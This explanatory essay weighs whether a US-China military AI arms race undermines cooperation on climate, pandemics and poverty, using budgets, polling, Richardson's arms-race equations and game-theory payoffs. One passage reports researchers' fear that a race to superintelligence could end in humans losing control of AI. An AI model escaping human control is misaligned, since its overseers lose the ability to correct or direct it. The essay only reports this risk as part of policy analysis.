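# Does an AI arms race with China undermine cooperation on climate, pandemics and poverty?

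## The argument against an AI arms race with China

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces for intelligence, planning, targeting, cyber operations, logistics and autonomous weapons. "Military AI" covers all of these uses. American politicians often describe it, and AI development in general, as a race that one country wins and the other loses. Critics of the race say it makes war and accidents more likely and damages cooperation on climate change, pandemics and poverty, which they think neither country can deal with alone. Their opponents say only a clear American lead in military technology will keep China from starting a war, most likely over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own.

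### The critics

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, an early statement of the case published in Foreign Policy, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the arms-race framing "both wrong and counterproductive". They thought it wrong because machine learning is a set of tools with uses ranging from recognising objects in images to generating symphonies, and it is far from clear what "winning" at it would mean. They thought it counterproductive because a government that sees AI as an arms race is much more reluctant to share data and software with a rival. They argued that this harms the development of tools for climate change, disaster response, pandemic prevention and human development, which already lagged behind commercial and military uses.

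That is a fairly narrow claim about AI that the two countries might build together. A refusal to share software does not by itself stop an emissions agreement or a vaccine shipment. Pascal and Hwang also wrote that outpacing rivals in the military and intelligence uses of AI was "important and worth the investment", so long as those uses did not dominate the US's whole approach to AI. They expected AI to improve existing weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. The Pentagon's latest budget request suggests that it disagrees.

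Michael Klare, a defence analyst, put more weight on money and universities. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House, urged the government to organise itself to win the AI competition with China. Klare wrote in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* that following this advice would shut down educational exchanges with China and let military technology absorb money that could have gone to medical research or climate work. The commission had not proposed ending exchanges and opposed cutting all scientific links, but it did want stricter visa checks on researchers from institutions with ties to the Chinese military and closer financial surveillance of American academics with Chinese connections. Klare doubted that anyone could run such a system without discriminating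 against Chinese scholars in general.

Jake Werner's 2024 Quincy Institute brief, *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, treats advanced technology as one part of a wider rivalry. Werner argues that great-power conflict would draw political will, money and talent away from climate and public health, and that nationalism already gives leaders in both countries an excuse to avoid hard choices. Werner also expects proxy conflicts to make matters worse in poorer countries. But Werner concedes that the record of cooperation between the two countries is "lamentably thin", with cautious rhetoric that rarely led to concrete work. If so, an arms race would destroy less existing cooperation than the critics' language suggests. Most of the loss would be work the two governments could have done together but didn't, such as joint research on energy storage or shared financing of clean energy in the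 developing world.

William Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, makes the most direct attack on military AI itself. *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy* (Hartung, 2025) criticizes Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software firm Palantir, who wants a new Manhattan Project to give the United States and its allies exclusive control of the best battlefield AI. Hartung replies that China has the resources and engineers to keep up, and that earlier predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority were wishful thinking, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. He also expects complex software to fail in combat, and the demand for speed to remove human operators from decisions to kill. He would rather see the best technical minds work on alternatives to fossil fuels and on preventing pandemics. *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*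 (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) develops another worry from that essay, that the United States might be more tempted to go to war if it thinks it can routinely intervene abroad with fewer casualties.

That last mechanism fits wars against weak opponents better than a war with China, which could strike back at American ships and bases no matter how few soldiers were in the first wave. The point about exclusive control is a stronger objection to Karp than to a more modest advocate of deterrence, whose case requires an advantage for only the next ten years, not the next fifty.

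None of these authors asks the United States to disarm. In The Nation, Klare recommends caution and close oversight when Congress funds military AI. Werner, in the Quincy Institute brief, proposes that the United States help its Asian allies build up their coastal and air defences while keeping a lighter presence there itself. Abou-Elias and Hartung argue that Palantir should be treated as an ordinary supplier and paid if its products pass the tests. All five texts are advocacy based on history and prediction, and none measures how much military competition has reduced cooperation.

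### The argument in steps

Put together, the critics' case consists of five claims:

1. Describing AI as a race changes policy. Leaders who believe they may fall behind spend more on weapons and become warier of exchange with the rival.
2. These policies feed an arms race, in which two or more rivals build up weapons unusually fast, each largely in response to the other. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before 1914.
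3. The arms race makes war more likely, because untested software can fail, machines leave people less time to decide, and fighting may look cheaper to those who order it.
4. The arms race also reduces cooperation on other matters. It breeds distrust, it brings restrictions on scientific and commercial exchange, and it diverts money and skilled people from civilian work.
5. Climate change, pandemics and poverty need both countries, so the loss of cooperation harms people far outside either of them.

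The idea that one side's policies feed the other side's build-up relies on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel less safe and arm in turn. Werner's Quincy Institute brief gives an example from the South China Sea, where Beijing sees its moves as protection against an American attempt to cut off Chinese trade. Other countries see those moves as a threat, and the American pushback then confirms the original Chinese fear. This can happen even if neither government has aggressive intentions. The dilemma is weaker for weapons that are plainly only defensive, which is one reason to prefer the coastal and air defences that Werner recommends. Military AI is hard to identify as purely defensive, because software that finds targets quickly is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a satellite photograph can't show which use is intended.

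The claim that solving the three problems requires both countries draws on the idea of a global public good, a benefit that reaches all countries whether or not they paid for it. Early warning of an epidemic is an example, because a country that spent nothing on the laboratory that detected it still gets time to prepare. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and too little gets done without some agreement.

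This reasoning overlooks that a problem can require both countries to act without requiring them to act together. China can build solar factories that lower emissions without US consent, and the United States can pay for malaria treatment in Africa without China's. Cooperation matters more in an outbreak inside China, because American spending can't replace virus samples or case counts that Chinese authorities withhold. Poverty fits the theory least well of the three, because most of the benefit of a road or a clinic goes to the people who live near it. The damage from a breakdown in relations will therefore vary considerably between problems.

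Some of these claims could also be true even if others are false. Race framing could damage science without an arms race, for example by leading to visa refusals that end joint research projects. Rivals can keep talking while they arm, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did at their summits in 2026.

A harm counts against the AI arms race only to the extent that it would have been smaller without one. Taiwan, tariffs and domestic politics also strain US-China relations, and Werner traces much of the hostility to the 2008 financial crisis and the weak growth that followed. Hartung describes how the dismantling of USAID, the American aid agency, deprived very poor people of food, clean water and medical care. Hartung attributes the dismantling to Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive in Washington, not to competition with China in military AI.

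The opposing argument relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Missiles on Taiwan's coast that could sink an invasion fleet, for example, might deter an invasion. On this view, China will build military AI whatever the United States does, and without a clear American lead, a war that would end cooperation on everything else becomes more likely. In an interview that Abou-Elias and Hartung quote, Karp says "You only stop war by having the best technology" and by frightening one's adversaries.

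Both camps fear war, but they disagree about whether an American lead would make it more or less likely. Pascal and Hwang partly agree with each.

### What the two armed forces are building

The Pentagon is working to put commercial AI models into battle management, threat detection and supply logistics, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. One of its better-known systems, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, an effort to identify militants in drone video. In 2018, thousands of Google employees petitioned their company to leave that project. This kind of AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The methods that find a face in a phone's photo album can also find a vehicle in drone footage. Other work aims to make many drones operate as a group, with a human commander setting the goal and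 software controlling the individual movements.

The money now on the table is very large. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, roughly 42 percent more than the year before. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, gives the aim as American "military dominance for decades to come". Within that total, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has a section of $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI:

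| Item | Request, fiscal 2027 | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training, software for joint operation |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Government-owned computing, from large data centres to containers near the front |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI "pace setting" projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

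Not all of this is strictly military AI. The drone line includes $14.4 billion for defences against hostile drones at more than 250 sites, $16.9 billion mainly for buying unmanned craft and $13.5 billion for logistics. Software that lets machines work together would get $4.5 billion. The infrastructure line is more directly about AI, but it would pay for general computing capacity, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that new data centres and supercomputers would support AI across the whole federal government. The same article describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" of data centres and supercomputers, which may well be part of the $46 billion, so adding the two could count some money twice. MeriTalk used a wider count that put AI and joint command and control together at $58.5 billion, including the $46 billion.

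Most of the attention went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose budget would jump from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The comparison overstates the growth in drone spending, because the Pentagon already had drone money elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) noted that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2026. The new request for both is about $74 billion. If the categories match, the request grew between four- and fivefold in a year, which is still unusually fast.

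Congress may not approve the money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the DAWG request is in the regular budget. The rest, like everything in the table, is part of a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was unsure whether Republicans had the votes.

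Senators have meanwhile moved some of the money into the ordinary annual bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get $4 billion, which is about 7 percent of what the administration asked for but many times its 2026 budget.

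Even if fully funded, the $102.5 billion would be about 7 percent of the Pentagon's request, so the critics' claim that money is being diverted from climate or health is mostly an argument about the defence budget as a whole. The Senate bargained over which weapons to buy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $92 billion more than the administration's regular request, for purposes including munitions, missile defence and shipbuilding. Any money Congress cuts from drones therefore seems more likely to go to missiles than to vaccines.

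Some of the American build-up is clearly about China. Defense One (2026) reported that DAWG took over from Replicator, a programme for thousands of cheap, expendable drones that the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China and dissolved in late 2025 after Congress had complained of slow progress. The Senate bill also has $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines. But Lieutenant General Steven Whitney used Ukraine as his example when he explained the drone request to DefenseScoop. In their statement, the senators name Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and Rogers wanted any extra bill to cover the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. Without a Chinese rival, the Pentagon would probably still be buying a lot of drones in 2026, though perhaps not for use across the Pacific.

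China publishes no comparable breakdown for AI or autonomy, so outsiders rely on estimates and what Chinese researchers disclose. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's most recent annual report on the Chinese military described the country's build-up as "historic". The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, as CBS News reported in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (December 2026). Werner's 2024 brief puts overall US military spending at about three times China's. Both figures can be right, since equipment is only one part of a defence budget, but they give very different impressions, and neither isolates AI spending.

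Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese military researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. This supports Hartung's doubts about exclusive control. A lead in AI models is also different from a military lead (an advantage in capability that armed forces have fielded), because the country that is behind in models can put its rival's to military use.

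An arms race requires Beijing to be arming in response to Washington, and there is less evidence for that than for the fact that it is arming. Werner points out in the Quincy Institute brief that Chinese military spending has been a stable share of the economy for decades, and the economy grew very fast over that time. Spending could therefore have risen this way without any American programme to respond to, although a stable share can hide a large shift towards AI within the military budget.

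## How calling AI a race changes policy

Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race to develop AI. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. But they saw some basis for the rhetoric, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

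The remedy depends on whether the harm comes from the rhetoric or from two armed forces trying to outbuild each other. Politicians could undo some of the damage done by rhetoric by talking differently, without giving up any weapons, but a change of language in Washington would do very little about damage caused by the military buildup itself.

### From slogan to policy

Once a government describes AI as a contest, each Chinese advance counts as an American loss, even one that only improves hospital scheduling. A three-month safety test then looks like a delay that helps China, and publishing research looks like helping a rival. Chatham House (2023) warned that states in an aggressive race might sidestep some ethical principles entirely, or value them only as a way to get ahead.

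Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American version of this story. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom also wrote the article. American fears began in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he replied that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

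Two military suppliers, Palantir and the data company Scale AI, made a similar argument when they cited China to press for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Both won large defence contracts in the same period. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase fits the critics' account, but China's military build-up over those years would explain it about as well.

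By 2025, the AI race with China had become an argument for almost any policy request. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The company cited the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

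But people have also used the word "race" to argue for opposite policies. The Biden administration thought that winning meant keeping advanced chips away from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought it meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wanted looser ones. Since both sides could use the slogan, it can't have decided the dispute. At most it narrowed the options to those that someone could present as a way to beat China.

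### The case for giving up regulation

Opponents of AI regulation have used the race argument most openly. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI even a month faster protects the country more than safety rules could. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI and called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership.

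Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

The evidence against a lasting lead is the strongest part of the article. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) still describes the American lead at the frontier as narrow. But chatbot scores don't measure military strength, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal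 if a war started in that time. Abiri accepts that the answer depends on what a temporary advantage would deliver.

Abiri's claim that good regulation often helps innovation has less direct support, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. Carmakers had decades to adapt to emissions standards, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

It is also hard to tell how much deregulation the race argument has caused, because companies resist regulation even in industries where nobody mentions China, and Abiri notes that claims of competitive necessity are older than AI. One recent case gives a rough idea of the argument's power. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Lawfare, advertisements for the ban used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Fear of China helped this very unusual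 proposal pass the House, but it wasn't enough to make the ban law.

China has a milder version of the same argument. Beijing's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values". Abiri sees this as an attempt to keep development fast without loosening political control. Officials in Beijing deliberate in private, so Abiri infers their motives from public statements and successive drafts, which makes the account of China less certain than that of the United States.

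The effect on cooperation between the two countries is less well documented than the effect on domestic rules. Abiri points out that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a 2023 summit on AI safety, contains only one binding commitment, to meet again. Governments often avoid binding themselves over a promising technology, so the weak text doesn't prove much about race framing. Samm Sacks gave Transformer a more specific example. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it fits the critics' argument that American race rhetoric weakens Chinese advocates of restraint.

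### What experiments and polls have found

A good way to test the effect of calling AI a race would be to describe it that way to some people and in neutral terms to others, then compare their views on military spending, regulation and cooperation with China. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest evidence on how calling AI a race changes policy is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Every respondent first read that an AI arms race was beginning, and some then read a further message. All of them said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Reading that such a race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war lowered support for more military investment by 27 percent. The other messages,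 including one that urged the United States to stay ahead of China, had little effect.

The experiment gives the critics only limited support. It suggests that warning about an arms race can reduce support for military AI, but not that advocating one increases it. The opening sentence about an arms race may have already influenced every respondent, and the experiment couldn't have detected that effect. Respondents who didn't read the warning about war also agreed about equally with arming and with cooperating. They apparently saw no conflict between the two, although the critics' argument depends on there being one.

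More recent polling suggests that many voters still want regulation when they hear about the race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of American voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. The survey can't show how the same people would have answered if the question hadn't mentioned China. Voters also may not be the audience that matters, because the newspaper advertisements, testimony and policy submissions that Transformer describes were mostly aimed at a few hundred officials and legislators.

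### Is China racing?

The effect of calling AI a race depends on which race people mean. Much of the debate in Washington is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable humans. Some Americans believe that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over all others. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, a writer who studies Chinese technology traces that phrase to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and is sceptical of the idea.

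Chinese government plans show little sign of the same belief. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state programme to build AGI would probably need. Chinese companies are spending far less than American ones, too. Zhipu AI, a leading developer, raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

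Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) says that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, also by Ó hÉigeartaigh, contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development.

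Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reached a similar but more careful judgement in October. They fear that a race to superintelligence could end in war or in humans losing control of AI, but they find that China "does not yet appear bent on" such a race. In their view, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were racing, "at any rate in public", and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. They add that the United States hasn't raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. They worry that China may start to race if it comes to believe the American claim that it is in one.

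Some evidence supports calling it a race. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology". The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. According to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), the US and Chinese governments both regard leadership in AI as central to economic and military power. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a "barely controlled" AI race between the two superpowers.

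Most of this evidence shows that China wants to be very good at AI, which nobody disputes, but not that it is sprinting towards superintelligence. How the government uses its computing power is better evidence than speeches, and so far it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. That judgement could quickly go out of date, though, and a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan.

This evidence does not settle whether China is in an arms race. A country can ignore superintelligence and still build thousands of autonomous drones, and an economic strategy such as the AI+ Initiative is poor evidence of whether it is doing so. "Fiction" is therefore a much better description of the alleged race to AGI than of the competition in military AI, which both countries are plainly building.

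Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that even the military competition is an arms race. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described the contest as an "adoption competition". Armed forces can buy or copy much of the technology but have more trouble working out how to use it, as they once did with tanks and aircraft. Scharre thinks finding the best uses matters more than being first. Scharre does worry about an arms race in speed, in which each side hands decisions to machines because the other might.

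The 1 percent figure may not last, because AI computing alone would be about 3 percent of the defence total in the administration's fiscal 2027 request. But Congress seems likely to refuse most of the money, in which case Scharre's description will hold for a while longer.

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that competition in research and adoption across whole economies is not really an arms race, and that describing it in military terms could lead to policies that make conflict more likely. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the 2025 AI Action Plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. An arms race can exist without a finish line, though, as long as two rivals keep arming in response to each other.

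### Does the framing cause the rivalry or result from it?

Defenders of a hard line can answer that China published its ambitions in 2017, American alarm followed, and the rhetoric only described what had already happened. They can add that disputes over Taiwan and trade would have made Washington suspicious of Chinese AI even if nobody had called it a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people talk about AI, also found competitive language among companies in Japan, Finland, India and China, not only the United States. Among institutions outside the United States, the French and Russian governments most often used it to motivate people.

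The race framing has not always followed what China was doing, however, so it is not only a description. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. After nine years, there is still no public sign of such a project.

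Grace Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, proposes that each country's behaviour reinforces the other's. American talk of a winner-takes-all contest gives China a reason to speed up, and China's response then seems to justify the talk. Werner's example is the $47.5 billion fund for chip manufacturing that China announced in May 2024, after the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. This was the third such fund in a decade, and China had been funding chip manufacturing since well before the restrictions, so they may have made the new fund larger or more urgent but didn't create the policy. The restrictions also probably alarmed Beijing more than any speech did. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, similarly warn that the race framing could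 become self-fulfilling in the future.

Events in 2026 suggest that calling AI a race doesn't always prevent cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Yet in May, Trump went to China and agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails, one of the few concrete results of the visit. ChinaFile attributes the agreement to American officials' fear of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The administration still talked about a race, but it was more worried about this threat.

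Most likely, the rivalry came first and calling AI a race has made it somewhat worse. The framing has probably affected American AI regulation more than military budgets, since Taiwan and China's growing navy would be reason enough for military spending.

### Sputnik and the benefits of fear

Fear of a rival can also lead governments to fund useful things. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The shock led the United States to create NASA and eventually to land people on the Moon. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which funded the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Advocates of an AI race like this precedent. The Intercept (2019) criticised an article that both described how Sputnik had "galvanized" the American government and raised the question of whether AI would bring another such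 moment.

Grace Werner opposes the race framing but concedes that hawkish talk about China was the only framing that made climate action and other investments possible. "Only" is probably too strong, but if Werner is even partly right, removing the rivalry would also have removed some of the money for clean energy. Critics would have to weigh that loss against any gain in cooperation.

Governments that fear falling behind a rival tend to fund the technologies they are competing over. The Sputnik scare brought money to rocketry and physics teaching. An AI race directs money to chips, data centres and drones, and some of the computing may also help medical or climate research. But it gives neither government a reason to share virus samples or laboratory data with the other, because a race discourages helping the rival. Sputnik is therefore mostly a precedent for more science funding at home,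 which is a separate benefit from more cooperation with China.

Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* credits the space race with helping to bring about one case of cooperation, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty came ten years after Sputnik, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites to protect. It also followed the Cuban missile crisis by five years, and that crisis had given both governments a reason for restraint that came more from the danger of nuclear missiles than from the race to the Moon.

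## How a military AI race could lead to war or accidents

Countries can arm against each other for decades without fighting. Sometimes the build-up levels off because they run short of money or decide they have enough weapons. The critics are right about the danger of war only if the military AI race doesn't level off, or if AI makes even a modest arms race more dangerous than earlier ones.

### When an arms race levels off

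Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. It has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first country's level of armament, usually its military spending, and dx/dt is the speed at which that level is changing. The letters y and dy/dt mean the same for the second country. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, explain the constants:

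- k and l are fear. The larger k is, the faster the first country arms in response to a given level of weapons in the second, and l does the same for the second country.
- a and b are the "internal brakes", which Richardson called "fatigue and expense". The more weapons a country already has, the more the cost holds it back.
- g and h are ill will that would persist even if neither country had any weapons. Negative values mean goodwill.

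The build-up stops when both speeds are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), with a matching expression for y. If ab is larger than kl, which roughly means that the restraints on arming are stronger than the fears driving it, the two countries approach this level from wherever they start. If ab isn't larger, and there is ill will on both sides, they never stop arming.

Suppose that a, b, g and h all equal 1 and both countries start with no weapons. The level each reaches then depends only on fear:

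| Fear (k and l) | Arms after 2 years | Arms after 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 63.9 | No limit |

When fear is 1.1 and each country has 10 units of arms, fear adds 11 to the speed of arming, the brake subtracts 10 and ill will adds 1, so both countries arm at a speed of 2. At 20 units, the speed is 3. This race never levels off, but after two years it looks very similar to the one that will level off at 10 units. We therefore can't tell from a single enormous budget request, such as the Pentagon's for 2027, which kind of race is under way.

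Doubling the ill will in the first row doubles the final level from 2 to 4, but only more fear or weaker brakes can make that race grow without limit. The dispute over Taiwan belongs mostly in the ill-will terms, g and h, because it would give each country a reason to arm even if the other had few weapons. Military AI is a bigger threat to stability if it raises the fear terms, k and l.

Distrust can raise k. A government that believes its rival's new drones are for coastal defence can leave some of them unmatched, which keeps k low. If it suspects the drones are for an invasion, or can't tell, it will want to match every one. Secrecy has much the same effect, since military planners who lack information usually prepare for the worst.

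Fear also changes from year to year. Martynyuk and colleagues let the constants vary over time and prove that a race without ill will is stable if ab is always at least (k + l)². The first row of the table narrowly passes this stricter test, and the second fails it. Failing doesn't prove that a race will escalate without limit, but swings in the two governments' fear can destabilise a race that looks stable at any one moment. Martynyuk and colleagues also think the media help to create hostility. If so, describing AI development as a race would be one source of that hostility.

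Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that both alliances reacted equally strongly to the other's arms (k) and were equally restrained by the burden of their own (a). Adding the two equations then predicts that total arms spending grows by (k − a) times its current size, plus a constant for ill will. Plotting growth against total spending should therefore give a straight line. The data fell very close to one, but there were only four points, which many other theories would also fit.

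More importantly, Richardson's model does not include war. One critic remarked that unlimited armament might more naturally end in bankruptcy. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, made a related criticism in a 2011 draft, *Arming and Arms Races*, that states in Richardson's equations make no choices. In Fearon's model, states decide in each period whether to build and whether to attack. Two evenly matched states may arm up to the first level at which neither would gain enough of an advantage from a sudden build-up, and then stop. In this model, an arms race can therefore end in a stable peace. AI might make that level harder to find, because a software update can improve thousands of existing drones overnight, whereas a battleship took years to build in full view.

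### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Game theory also puts the choice back, by asking what each government would do given what the other might do. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, yet both sides would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the following payoffs to represent the view they oppose, that a country should race to build AGI. In this version the first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one:

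| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

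Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs. In their version, if both sides race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because racing raises the risk of catastrophes such as nuclear war. A side that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because its lead may be too small or too brief to bring dominance if the rival can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

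That is correct only in a strict sense. With the new numbers, racing alone has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and if the other side races, racing yields 1 while holding back yields 0. A government that was at all unsure whether its rival would hold back would therefore still race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation brings additional benefits, including joint work on AI safety. If these raise the payoff for mutual restraint even slightly above 3, the best response to restraint is restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

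The stag hunt comes from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think global AI competition is closer to this game than to a race. With illustrative payoffs of 3 for a share of the stag and 1 for a rabbit, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
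|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| US races | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither government now wants to race if it expects the other to hold back, so the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. If the payoffs measure how much each outcome is worth, the United States should hold back when it thinks the chance that China will do the same is more than one in three. If holding back alone could mean losing a war, and is therefore worth −5 instead of 0, that chance has to be more than three in four.

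In a stag hunt, reliable information about each other's plans may be enough for the two sides to cooperate, because neither gains by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has an incentive to cheat, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties, or at least a long relationship in which each can retaliate if the other cheats.

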